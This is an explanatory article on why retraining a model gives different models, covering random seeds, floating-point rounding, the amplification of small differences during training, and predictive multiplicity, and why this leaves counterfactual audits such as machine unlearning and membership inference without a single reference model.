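# Training nondeterminism and the lack of a single reference model for safety audits

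## What is a reference model, and which audits depend on one?

Training a machine-learning model twice on the same data with the same settings generally produces two different models. This training nondeterminism matters for audits of AI systems because many audits compare the model being audited with another model, called the *reference model*. For example, to find out whether a developer has removed a patient's records from a model, an auditor may compare it with a model trained without those records. Usually nobody has built the reference model, and an auditor who builds one gets only one of many possible models, all about equally suitable for the comparison.

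### Recipes, runs and checkpoints

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. To set them, a training program starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the model on a small batch of examples, computes a measure of error called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. The *training recipe* is everything that specifies this process except chance: the data, the architecture (the form of the function), the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights) and the settings. Chance enters through the starting weights and the order of the examples, among other places. Both come from a random-number generator, and the *seed* is the number that starts the generator. A *training run* is one complete execution of this process, and a *checkpoint* is a model's weights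 saved at one moment, usually the end of the run.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, describe a checkpoint as one sample from a recipe. Let A be the training procedure and D the dataset. Because training involves chance, A(D) is a random variable rather than a fixed set of weights. Each run draws one set of weights, and the recipe determines only how probable each set is. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also treat training as sampling from a distribution over final weights that depends on the dataset.

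Any measurement of the trained model is then random too. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits such a measurement into two parts, which in the notation used here read

f(D, ξ) = F(D) + e(D, ξ),

where ξ stands for all the random choices of one run, F(D) is the average result over all possible runs, and e is noise that averages to zero. The noise in one run affects every question that a tester puts to the resulting model, so the errors on different questions tend to go together. A longer test therefore does not reliably average the noise away. More training runs do.

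Many developers publish the random seed they trained with, but this does not settle which model is the reference. In a random sample of documentation pages for language models on the sharing site Hugging Face, Choi and colleagues found a fixed seed on 56% of pages, and in 84% of those cases the seed was 42, a common software default. A seed selects only one of the models the recipe can produce. The model from seed 42 is no more correct than the model from seed 43, and even the same seed can give a different model on different hardware or software versions.

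### One best model or many

This difficulty does not arise for models whose loss is strictly convex, as in ordinary linear regression with enough varied data. Plotted against the weights, such a loss forms a single bowl with one lowest point. A sound training procedure reaches that point wherever it starts, so A(D) is effectively constant. The reference model for a comparison "without these examples" is the model at the new lowest point after those examples are removed.

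Much of the classical theory was developed for this case. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how a model's weights would shift if one training example counted for less. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain, the standard derivation assumes a loss with a unique minimum and a training procedure that finds it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that the estimates are nearly perfect in convex settings but much less accurate for large neural networks.

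Convexity alone does not guarantee a single reference. For example, a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on one example, with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 1. Its loss, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², is convex but equals zero along the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the example perfectly, yet for the new input (1, 0) one model predicts 1 and the other 0. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models that have more weights than the data can determine and are trained on two datasets one after the other. Reversing the order leads to different weights. If a developer then applies the same removal procedure to both models, using only the data to be removed, the two models' predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps. Past a certain point, the models cannot both match the same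 reference.

The loss of a neural network is non-convex and has many low regions of about the same depth. Random choices made during training affect which of them a run reaches, so "the model without these examples" does not refer to a single model.

### Audits with a counterfactual standard

A counterfactual standard judges something by what would have happened if some fact had been different. Courts use one when they ask what a victim would have earned without the accident. Several kinds of AI audit also use one, and the fact imagined to be different is usually something about the training data.

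**Machine unlearning** is the attempt to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition based on a typical case, in which a company trains a model to guess people's ages from photographs and some of those people later ask for their data to be deleted. Their photographs form the *forget set*, S, and the rest of the training data, D, forms the *retain set*, D ∖ S. The company alters its original model to produce the *unlearned model*, which is judged against the *retrained model*, A(D ∖ S), produced by running the training algorithm A from scratch on the retain set alone. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) calls retraining the gold standard, though it is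 typically too expensive. An auditor needs this standard because accuracy on the forget set means little by itself. A model that was never trained on a person's photograph may still guess their age correctly, because it learned to estimate age from other people's photographs.

**Membership inference** means using a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. A writer might use it to find out whether a developer trained on a particular book. A model may predict a text well only because the text is easy to predict, so the stronger methods compare the model with other models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits this idea to Shokri and colleagues, who trained "shadow models" to imitate the model under test, some with the record in question and some without it. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership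 inference attacks on large language models* (2025), later methods need anywhere from one or two reference models to hundreds.

How closely a reference must match the audited model is partly an empirical question. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) inserted documents into the later training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a public recipe, and ranked documents by how likely they were to have been in the training data. It compared four options: no reference, an earlier public checkpoint, a run with a different seed, and the exact counterfactual, which had the same seed and the same data except where the inserted documents had replaced other text. An outside auditor would not have the exact counterfactual, but the run with a different seed kept 92% of its advantage over guessing. A different seed therefore does not weaken every comparison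 equally.

**Data attribution** is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which a researcher removes one example, trains again and measures what changed. Some of that change is due to chance rather than the removal. *f-INE* (2025) warns that a decision based on a single run, such as deleting an example that seems to matter little, may turn out badly in the next run. Averaging over seeds helps but requires many more training runs. To check its estimates for 50 training examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds, each with one run on all the data and 50 leave-one-out runs, for a total of 2,550.

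**Safety claims about a recipe** often involve an unstated reference. For example, a developer might test one checkpoint, find that it refuses harmful requests, and credit the safety training. That conclusion holds only if other runs of the recipe would also refuse. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that jailbreak benchmarks test one checkpoint but treat the result as a property of its data and safety training.

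Regulators also use the term "reference model", but in a different sense. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of advanced general-purpose models can sign under the European Union's AI Act. It exempts a developer from commissioning independent external evaluations of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference is a real model that was already on the market before the code appeared or whose risks the developer has assessed and judged acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that add no material risk. Under the code's glossary, such comparisons concern a single model version. They therefore don't rely on a hypothetical model, but the result covers only the versions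 that the developer compared.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains a classifier that sorts photographs of people into age groups. The people in 100 of the photographs ask for deletion, and the company applies an unlearning method. The unlearned model classifies 83 of the 100 photographs correctly. An auditor retrains the model from scratch without those photographs five times, using a different seed each time. Under the auditor's rule, the unlearned model passes if its score is within two percentage points of the reference.

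| Retrained model | Score on the forget set | Unlearned model's score minus this score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | +5 | Fail: influence of the photographs seems to remain |
| 2 | 82% | +1 | Pass |
| 3 | 84% | −1 | Pass |
| 4 | 85% | −2 | Pass |
| 5 | 86% | −3 | Fail: the method seems to have removed too much |

An auditor who could do only one retraining run would have reported one of these rows as the result. The two failures are in opposite directions. The rule would also fail retrained model 1 when it is tested against each of the other four, even though that model was never trained on the photographs.

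Models with the same total score can give different answers on individual photographs, so comparing the unlearned model with the mean of the five retrained models' scores, which is exactly 83%, can miss important differences. Suppose that all five retrained models put Anna in the wrong age group and get Ben right, while the unlearned model gets Ben wrong and still gets Anna right, as the original model did. The two differences cancel in the total, but Anna, who asked for deletion, has reason to complain. Two models that each make 17 mistakes on 100 photographs can differ in this way on as many as 34 of them. Triantafillou and colleagues found that two real unlearning methods could look alike on an overall measure but behave very differently on many examples in the forget set, so they made their comparison example by example.

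Comparing models on individual photographs still does not provide a single reference. If three retrained models get a photograph right and two get it wrong, the unlearned model will agree with some of them whether it is right or wrong.

The eight-point spread is deliberately large, for illustration. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers with different seeds for each of their test settings, and found that the average scores of retrained models usually varied less than those of unlearned models. Much of the luck in such an audit may therefore come from which original model the unlearning method started from.

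### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a recipe

An auditor may want to know about a particular checkpoint or about the training recipe that produced it. A hospital that has installed a model needs to know how that model behaves, and it can test the model directly. If the hospital will retrain the model on new patient data every year, or if a supplier runs one training procedure separately for each customer, it also matters how the recipe's other models behave, and testing one checkpoint gives only a single sample of the models the recipe can produce.

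Choi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect false statements in other AI systems' answers, changing only the seed. Most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but 12 fell below 0.70, and several of those were close to guessing. Testing one of the good checkpoints would not reveal this one-in-five risk of failure. The average over all runs, 0.884, is not much help either, because almost no run scored near it. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) documents a small Turkish language model whose released recipe, run with three seeds on identical data, gave 3, 9 and 18 failures on the same 50-trial test.

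Published documentation rarely lets a reader answer the question about the recipe. Choi and colleagues examined the pages of 300 models. Three gave results from more than one training run, and none stated how often runs fail. From December 2027 at the earliest, Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy that users can expect, but the Act does not prescribe how to measure it. For systems that the provider retrains, Choi and colleagues interpret the accuracy requirement as applying to the recipe, because measuring one checkpoint does not show how accurate the next version will be.

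Counterfactual audits mix the two questions. "What did this example do to this model?" sounds like a question about a checkpoint, but the other half of the comparison, A(D ∖ S), comes from a recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom make the consequence precise for data attribution. If p is a prediction of some measurement f on a retrained model, then

E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the variance between runs, and no method that uses only the data can reduce it. If the five retrained models in the invented example were the only possible ones, the best prediction of a retrained model's score would be 83%, and the variance would still be 8, a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this term by fixing the starting weights, the data order and all other random choices, so that only the data can change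 the outcome. This restores a single reference model, but only for one set of random choices. For a claim about the recipe, they suggest averaging over seeds.

Some questions that seem to be about a checkpoint can't be answered by examining its weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce identical weights, at the precision at which computers store them. A developer therefore cannot prove it has removed someone's data by showing that its model's weights match those of a model trained without that data. It has to give auditable evidence of the procedure it carried out.

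## Why does training the same model twice give two different models?

Training programs deliberately make some random choices because models tend to learn better that way. The rest of the randomness in a training run is a side effect of how computers do arithmetic. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind algorithmic noise and the second implementation noise. Either one alone is enough to produce a different model.

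### Deliberate randomness

A training program draws the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve whose width depends on how many inputs each neuron (a single unit of the network) receives. If all neurons started with the same weights, those in the same layer would receive the same corrections and stay identical. The program also shuffles the examples, often before each *epoch* (one full pass through the data), and cuts them into batches. Each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction, so changing the order changes the sequence of steps.

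Two optional techniques add more randomness. *Data augmentation* randomly alters examples, for instance by flipping or cropping a photograph, to make the training data more varied. *Dropout* switches off a random part of the network at each step to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one part.

A seed fixes all these choices on one machine, but not necessarily on another. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences of random numbers. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI training.)

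### Rounding and the order of addition

Even with the same random choices, two runs can differ because computers round. They store most numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first line, each 0.4 is lost to rounding separately. In the second, the two 0.4s are added first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 comes to either 16,777,216 or 16,777,218, depending on which addition the computer does first.

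Training involves a vast number of long sums. A GPU speeds them up by splitting each sum into parts and computing them at the same time. In some GPU programs, each part is added to the running total as soon as it is ready, an operation called atomic addition. The order in which the parts are added depends on hardware timing, which can vary from run to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, names atomic addition as a frequent cause of nondeterministic training.

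Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the GPU programs used in a language model's forward pass, which computes its output, are all deterministic. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, a central component of language models.

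A fixed order of addition may also hold for only one hardware setup. Developers spread large models over many GPUs, and changing the number of GPUs changes how the sums are split. Rhyner and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on four GPUs instead of two and kept everything else the same. Some of its next-word predictions changed even before any training. With numbers stored in 4 bits, a format that makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16 bits.

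Data order can affect the result through rounding alone. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which run deterministically by design. They put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and changed only their order between runs. The ten models should have been identical, because order within a batch makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but their predictions diverged.

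The initial differences are tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports that nondeterminism changed the output of one operation in NVIDIA's cuDNN library by 0.003%.

### How training amplifies small differences

A made-up model with one weight, w, and a loss of (w² − 1)² shows how training can amplify a small difference. The loss is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1, with a ridge between them at w = 0. Each training step moves the weight downhill by 0.1 times the slope. Near the ridge, each step multiplies w by about 1.4, so two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart. After 25 steps, their weights are about 1 and −1. The difference between them has grown from 0.002 to about 2, although both models have the same loss. If the loss were w², which has only one lowest point, each step would multiply w by 0.8 and the two runs would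 converge.

The same reasoning applies to a network with many weights. Let δ be a small difference between the weights of two copies that take a training step on the same batch. With plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, the difference after the step is approximately

δ′ ≈ (I − ηH)δ,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves upward in every direction and the steps are small enough, δ shrinks. In directions where the loss curves downward, as on a ridge, δ grows.

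Summers and Dinneen measured how much variation comes from each source. They used ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 models for 500 epochs, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They then did another 100 runs with the smallest change they could make. In each run, they picked one weight at random and moved its starting value to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

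| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagree | Correlation between two models' outputs | Accuracy gained by averaging two models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.871 | 1.81 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.83 |
| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | 0.873 | 1.76 |
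| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.82 |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% | 0.874 | 1.82 |

The last column also measures difference, because averaging two identical models would gain nothing. On every measure, the tiny change to one weight produced about as much variation as all the other sources together. Any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same amplification, so an engineer cannot remove a share of the variation by removing one source.

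In one pair of runs that Summers and Dinneen tracked, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch and by more than 10 points after the third. By the end they were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. The average disagreement in the table shows that models still differ even when their accuracies end up this close.

The pattern held for a small language model, where two models' predictions differed in 17.7% of cases after a change to one weight and in 17.4% when all sources of nondeterminism varied. It also held for a larger classifier on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection (20.6% and 20.7%). The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits (0.30% and 0.56%). Linear models, whose loss is convex, did not amplify the change, and none of their test predictions differed, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

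### When a small change matters

The effect of varying a single source of randomness depends on how long training lasts. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation. After one epoch, varying only one of the three gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all of them. After 64 epochs, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all three varied.

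Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. In training runs of 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged models disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while models with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short runs the figures were 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%. Fixing the seeds therefore removes some of the disagreement in short runs, but most of it remains even then. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks for each source of variation in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*. They also found that the sources had different effects early in training and that these differences faded later.

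The timing of a change matters too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to some point, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end with identical random choices, so that any further difference came from amplification alone. To compare the final weights θ and θ′, they measured the *loss barrier*, the highest rise in loss along the straight line between them:

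max over α of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′), with α between 0 and 1.

Here ℓ is the loss on the training data. A barrier near zero suggests that both models ended in the same valley of the loss, and a high barrier means they ended in different valleys.

In a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start of training produced a high barrier. The same changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more slowly at the start each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, although the formula for δ′ predicts that it would if the curvature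 stayed constant.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, for example if they contain the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to reorder the neurons of one copy to match the other, and the barriers did not fall. They could not rule out that a better matching method would lower them, but the result suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

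Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the choices differed from the start. This result does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because the random choices kept differing until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change. The two experiments also measured different things. Models in the same valley can still give different answers on individual examples, so a low barrier does not mean that an audit would find the models interchangeable.

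Developers usually add safety behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Fine-tuning starts from weights that have already passed the most sensitive stage of training, and Kwok and colleagues found it far more stable than training from scratch. More training before fine-tuning did not always improve stability. Of the checkpoints they tested for the language model BERT, the most heavily trained gave the highest barriers on two of the five language tasks. OLMo, another language model, also became less stable in some cases when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

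### Can the variation be switched off?

Two training runs can produce different models even when their random seeds are the same. When Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with fixed seeds and ordinary GPU software, pairs of models disagreed on 14.68% of test images, almost as many as with varying seeds and deterministic software (14.89%). *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that language model reruns with the same seed differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats, the usual unit for language model loss.

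Common training software has a deterministic mode, which replaces operations whose order of addition can vary. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes, however, that PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training on that company's chips, says the mode is off by default and runs slower.

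The slowdown from deterministic mode depends on the network and the chip. Zhuang and colleagues measured GPU time on ten common image networks. On NVIDIA's V100 chip, deterministic mode took 1.01 times as long as normal for MobileNet and 1.85 times as long for VGG-19. Their largest slowdown was on the older P100 chip, where a test network with large filters took 7.46 times the normal GPU time.

More recent figures are mostly lower. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports an overhead of 20–30% for PyTorch's general deterministic mode, but reduced this to about 1% by rewriting the one operation that caused the nondeterminism. For large language models, *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a program that computes attention, can lower its throughput by up to 37.9%. That figure covers only the attention step,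 not all of training. *DASH* offers a schedule that makes the backward pass of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times faster. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. DeepSeek built deterministic training into the software for its V4 models and reports minimal slowdown.

Getting identical results on different kinds of hardware is harder. Donaghy and colleagues call this reproducibility, to distinguish it from determinism on one machine. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order and computes each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard PyTorch.

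Rhyner and colleagues made the order of addition irrelevant instead. If a computer adds numbers without rounding until the end, every order gives the same answer. This is normally slow, but for 99.2% of the outputs they measured in 4-bit training, the standard 32-bit total had enough digits to hold every intermediate sum exactly. Their software checks for this quickly where it can and uses slower exact arithmetic elsewhere. For 200 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model trained identically on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each step took 11.8–60.5% longer with larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer with smaller ones. A full training run has far more than 200 steps, but repeating training exactly on different makers' chips no longer has to take several times as long as normal training.

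### Why a repeatable run is not a reference model

Exact repetition lets an auditor check that a published model came from the declared data and code, for example by replaying training steps. It does not make that model the correct one for a comparison, because a run from any other seed would be just as repeatable. Determinism makes f(D, ξ) repeatable for one set of random choices ξ, but the average F(D) and the spread around it remain unknown. Summers and Dinneen ran cuDNN in deterministic mode and varied only the starting weights, and the models' predictions still differed on 10.7% of test images.

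Making a run reproducible also involves arbitrary choices. Donaghy and colleagues, for example, round extremely small numbers to zero on every device because Apple's GPUs already do so. Keeping those numbers would have been just as legitimate, and because training amplifies small differences, it could have led to a different model.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that deterministic software is critical for safety in areas such as health care, because training noise affects some groups more than others. They trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities in which few of the men and older people had the feature the models were learning to recognise. Accuracy for older people varied between runs by up to 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. For men, the rate at which the models missed the feature varied by up to 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Determinism would let a developer reproduce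 one of these runs exactly, but it would also reproduce any poor results for a particular group.

A counterfactual audit faces a further problem, because removing data changes the path of training even if the seed stays the same. Suppose a program trains on twelve examples, in order, in batches of four. Removing example 2 changes every batch:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
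| Without example 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |

If the program shuffles the examples, removing one of twelve may also put the other eleven in a completely different order, even with the same seed. A similar problem arises with language models. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues joined all documents into one long stream and cut it into pieces of 4,097 tokens (words or parts of words), so deleting a document would generally shift the boundaries of every later piece. Jordan found that changing only the first batch had an effect similar to that of changing one weight. In long training, changing one weight had almost as large an effect as using a new seed.

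An auditor can avoid the shift by leaving a gap where the removed example was and holding every other random choice fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. The missing example still changes at least one training step, and training can amplify that change like any other. In Summers and Dinneen's setting, a model trained without one photograph would probably disagree with the original on about one test image in ten, even if the model had learned almost nothing from the photograph. Removing a different photograph would probably cause about as much disagreement, so the amount of disagreement is a poor measure of a photograph's influence.

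The amplification may be weaker if the removed data appear only late in training. An image classifier usually sees every photograph in its first epoch. In a 500-epoch run, that epoch is the first 0.2% of training and falls within the stage that Kwok and colleagues found most sensitive. A language model may see a document only once. If that happens near the end of training, the same findings suggest that removing the document would be less likely to send training towards a different loss valley.

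## How often do equally accurate models disagree?

How often equally accurate models disagree depends on how many are compared. Two fully trained image classifiers from the same recipe typically disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. Across a hundred runs, the share of images that at least two models label differently can reach half.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error (Hsu and Calmon, *Rashomon Capacity*, 2022). Companies call the same problem "churn", according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026). A new model that changes predictions without improving accuracy can disrupt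 software built around the old model.

The *Rashomon set* gives "about equally good" an exact meaning. Let H be a class of models, such as all networks with one architecture, let L(h) be the error of model h, and let h₀ be a baseline, usually the most accurate model available. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}.

If the baseline is wrong on 10% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class with an error of 11% or less. The choice of ε is a judgement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use, since the best model on past data may not be the best on new cases.

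Unlike a reference distribution, a Rashomon set includes every good enough model in the class, even those that no training run would ever reach, and assigns them no probabilities. A training recipe can also produce models outside the set, such as those from the failed runs that Choi and colleagues observed.

### Measuring disagreement

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement on individual cases among models of about equal accuracy. The simplest measure is *pairwise disagreement*, the share of cases on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs. Marx and colleagues define two others. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set differs from the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set differs from the baseline. For n cases x₁, …, xₙ,

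ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Ambiguity allows a different model for each case, while discrepancy requires one model for all of them.

In the following invented example, four models each answer four of five yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is the baseline.

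| Case | Correct answer | A | B | C | D | Pairs of models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No | No | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 6 |

On each of cases 3, 4 and 5, at least one model differs from A, so ambiguity is 60%. Models B and D each differ from A on two cases and C differs on none, so discrepancy is 40%. Pairwise disagreement, averaged over the six pairs, is 33%. All three figures describe the same four models, so saying that models "disagree on 40% of cases" means little without naming the measure.

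Ambiguity matters most to the people a model makes decisions about, because it counts everyone whose result depends on which model the developer chose. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) interprets ambiguity as the share of cases that would be left without a prediction if an organisation declined to use any prediction that conflicted with a competing model's.

Accuracy limits discrepancy. Two models that answer yes or no can differ only on cases where exactly one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed 2L(h₀) + ε. In the example this limit is 40%, which models B and D both reach. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different models can err on different cases. Marx and colleagues construct a problem with 100 cases and four linear models, each wrong on a different 25. Any two of the models differ on 50 cases, and ambiguity is 100%. Adding models to a collection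 can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, so ambiguity measured with 10 models is not directly comparable to ambiguity measured with 100.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure each case separately. The *self-consistency* of a case is the probability that two models from the same training procedure give it the same answer. If B₀ of B models answer no and B₁ answer yes, the estimate is

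SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For case 3 in the table, this gives 1 − (2 × 1 × 3)/(4 × 3) = 0.5, which matches the 3 of 6 pairs that agree. With many models, self-consistency ranges from 1 for a unanimous answer to about 0.5 for an even split. It does not depend on the correct answer, so a recipe can score 1 even if its models are always wrong.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Each forest used a different random resample of the same training data, so the results include variation in the data as well as in training. For about half the people in the test set, the forests split about 82 to 18 or more evenly (a self-consistency below 0.7). For nearly a quarter, they split almost evenly. Differences in error rates between racial groups were nevertheless fairly small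 on average.

All of these measures count final answers, which can exaggerate a conflict. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, their answers differ although the models nearly agree. Hsu and Calmon propose *Rashomon Capacity*, which uses the probabilities directly. For one case, let h(x) be the list of probabilities that model h assigns to the possible answers. The capacity is 2^C, with

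C = max over P of min over q of E[KL(h(x) ‖ q)].

Here P is a set of weights on the models, E is the average under those weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For any choice of weights, q is the distribution closest to all the models on average. The formula uses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible. A capacity of 1 means all models give identical probabilities, and a capacity of 2 in a yes-or-no task means one model gives "yes" a probability of 1 while another gives "no" a probability of 1.

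The capacity is about 1.0002 for the 51% and 49% models. It is only about 1.44 for models that give "yes" probabilities of 90% and 10%, so even a moderate value can reflect a serious conflict. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both kinds of measure, since people usually receive the decision and not the probability.

### Typical and possible disagreement

A researcher can collect equally accurate models by rerunning a training recipe or by searching the model class for models that disagree as much as possible. Reruns provide an estimate of how much disagreement is typical of the recipe, while a search provides an estimate of how much is possible at a given accuracy, which can be much larger.

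Marx and colleagues searched exhaustively among linear models for COMPAS, using a solver to find, for each person in the data, the most accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction. The person counted towards ambiguity if that model's error was within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. They also fitted 1,100 linear models in the ordinary way, varying only the strength of a penalty on large weights, and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. These models differed in a setting rather than the seed, but the comparison shows how much disagreement a convenient sample of models can miss.

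The search also found that multiplicity can affect groups unequally. In a related dataset on violent crime, 72.9% of African American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants had a prediction that at least one nearly equally accurate model would reverse.

An exhaustive search is not practical for neural networks. For each possible answer to a case, Hsu and Calmon start from a trained network and change its weights to raise the probability of that answer, stopping when the overall loss passes the limit. This method found more multiplicity than 100 networks trained from different starting weights. It may still miss some models, and any search that doesn't cover the whole Rashomon set underestimates the possible multiplicity.

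In practice, equally accurate models sometimes disagree less than this. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a risk score called RisCanvi informs decisions about prisoners. They found 78 simple scoring rules of similar accuracy, all with small differences in error rates between groups and none in which a worse risk indicator lowered a person's score. Two rules chosen at random agreed on 91% of predictions, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. The rules gave very different weights to the same facts, but most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

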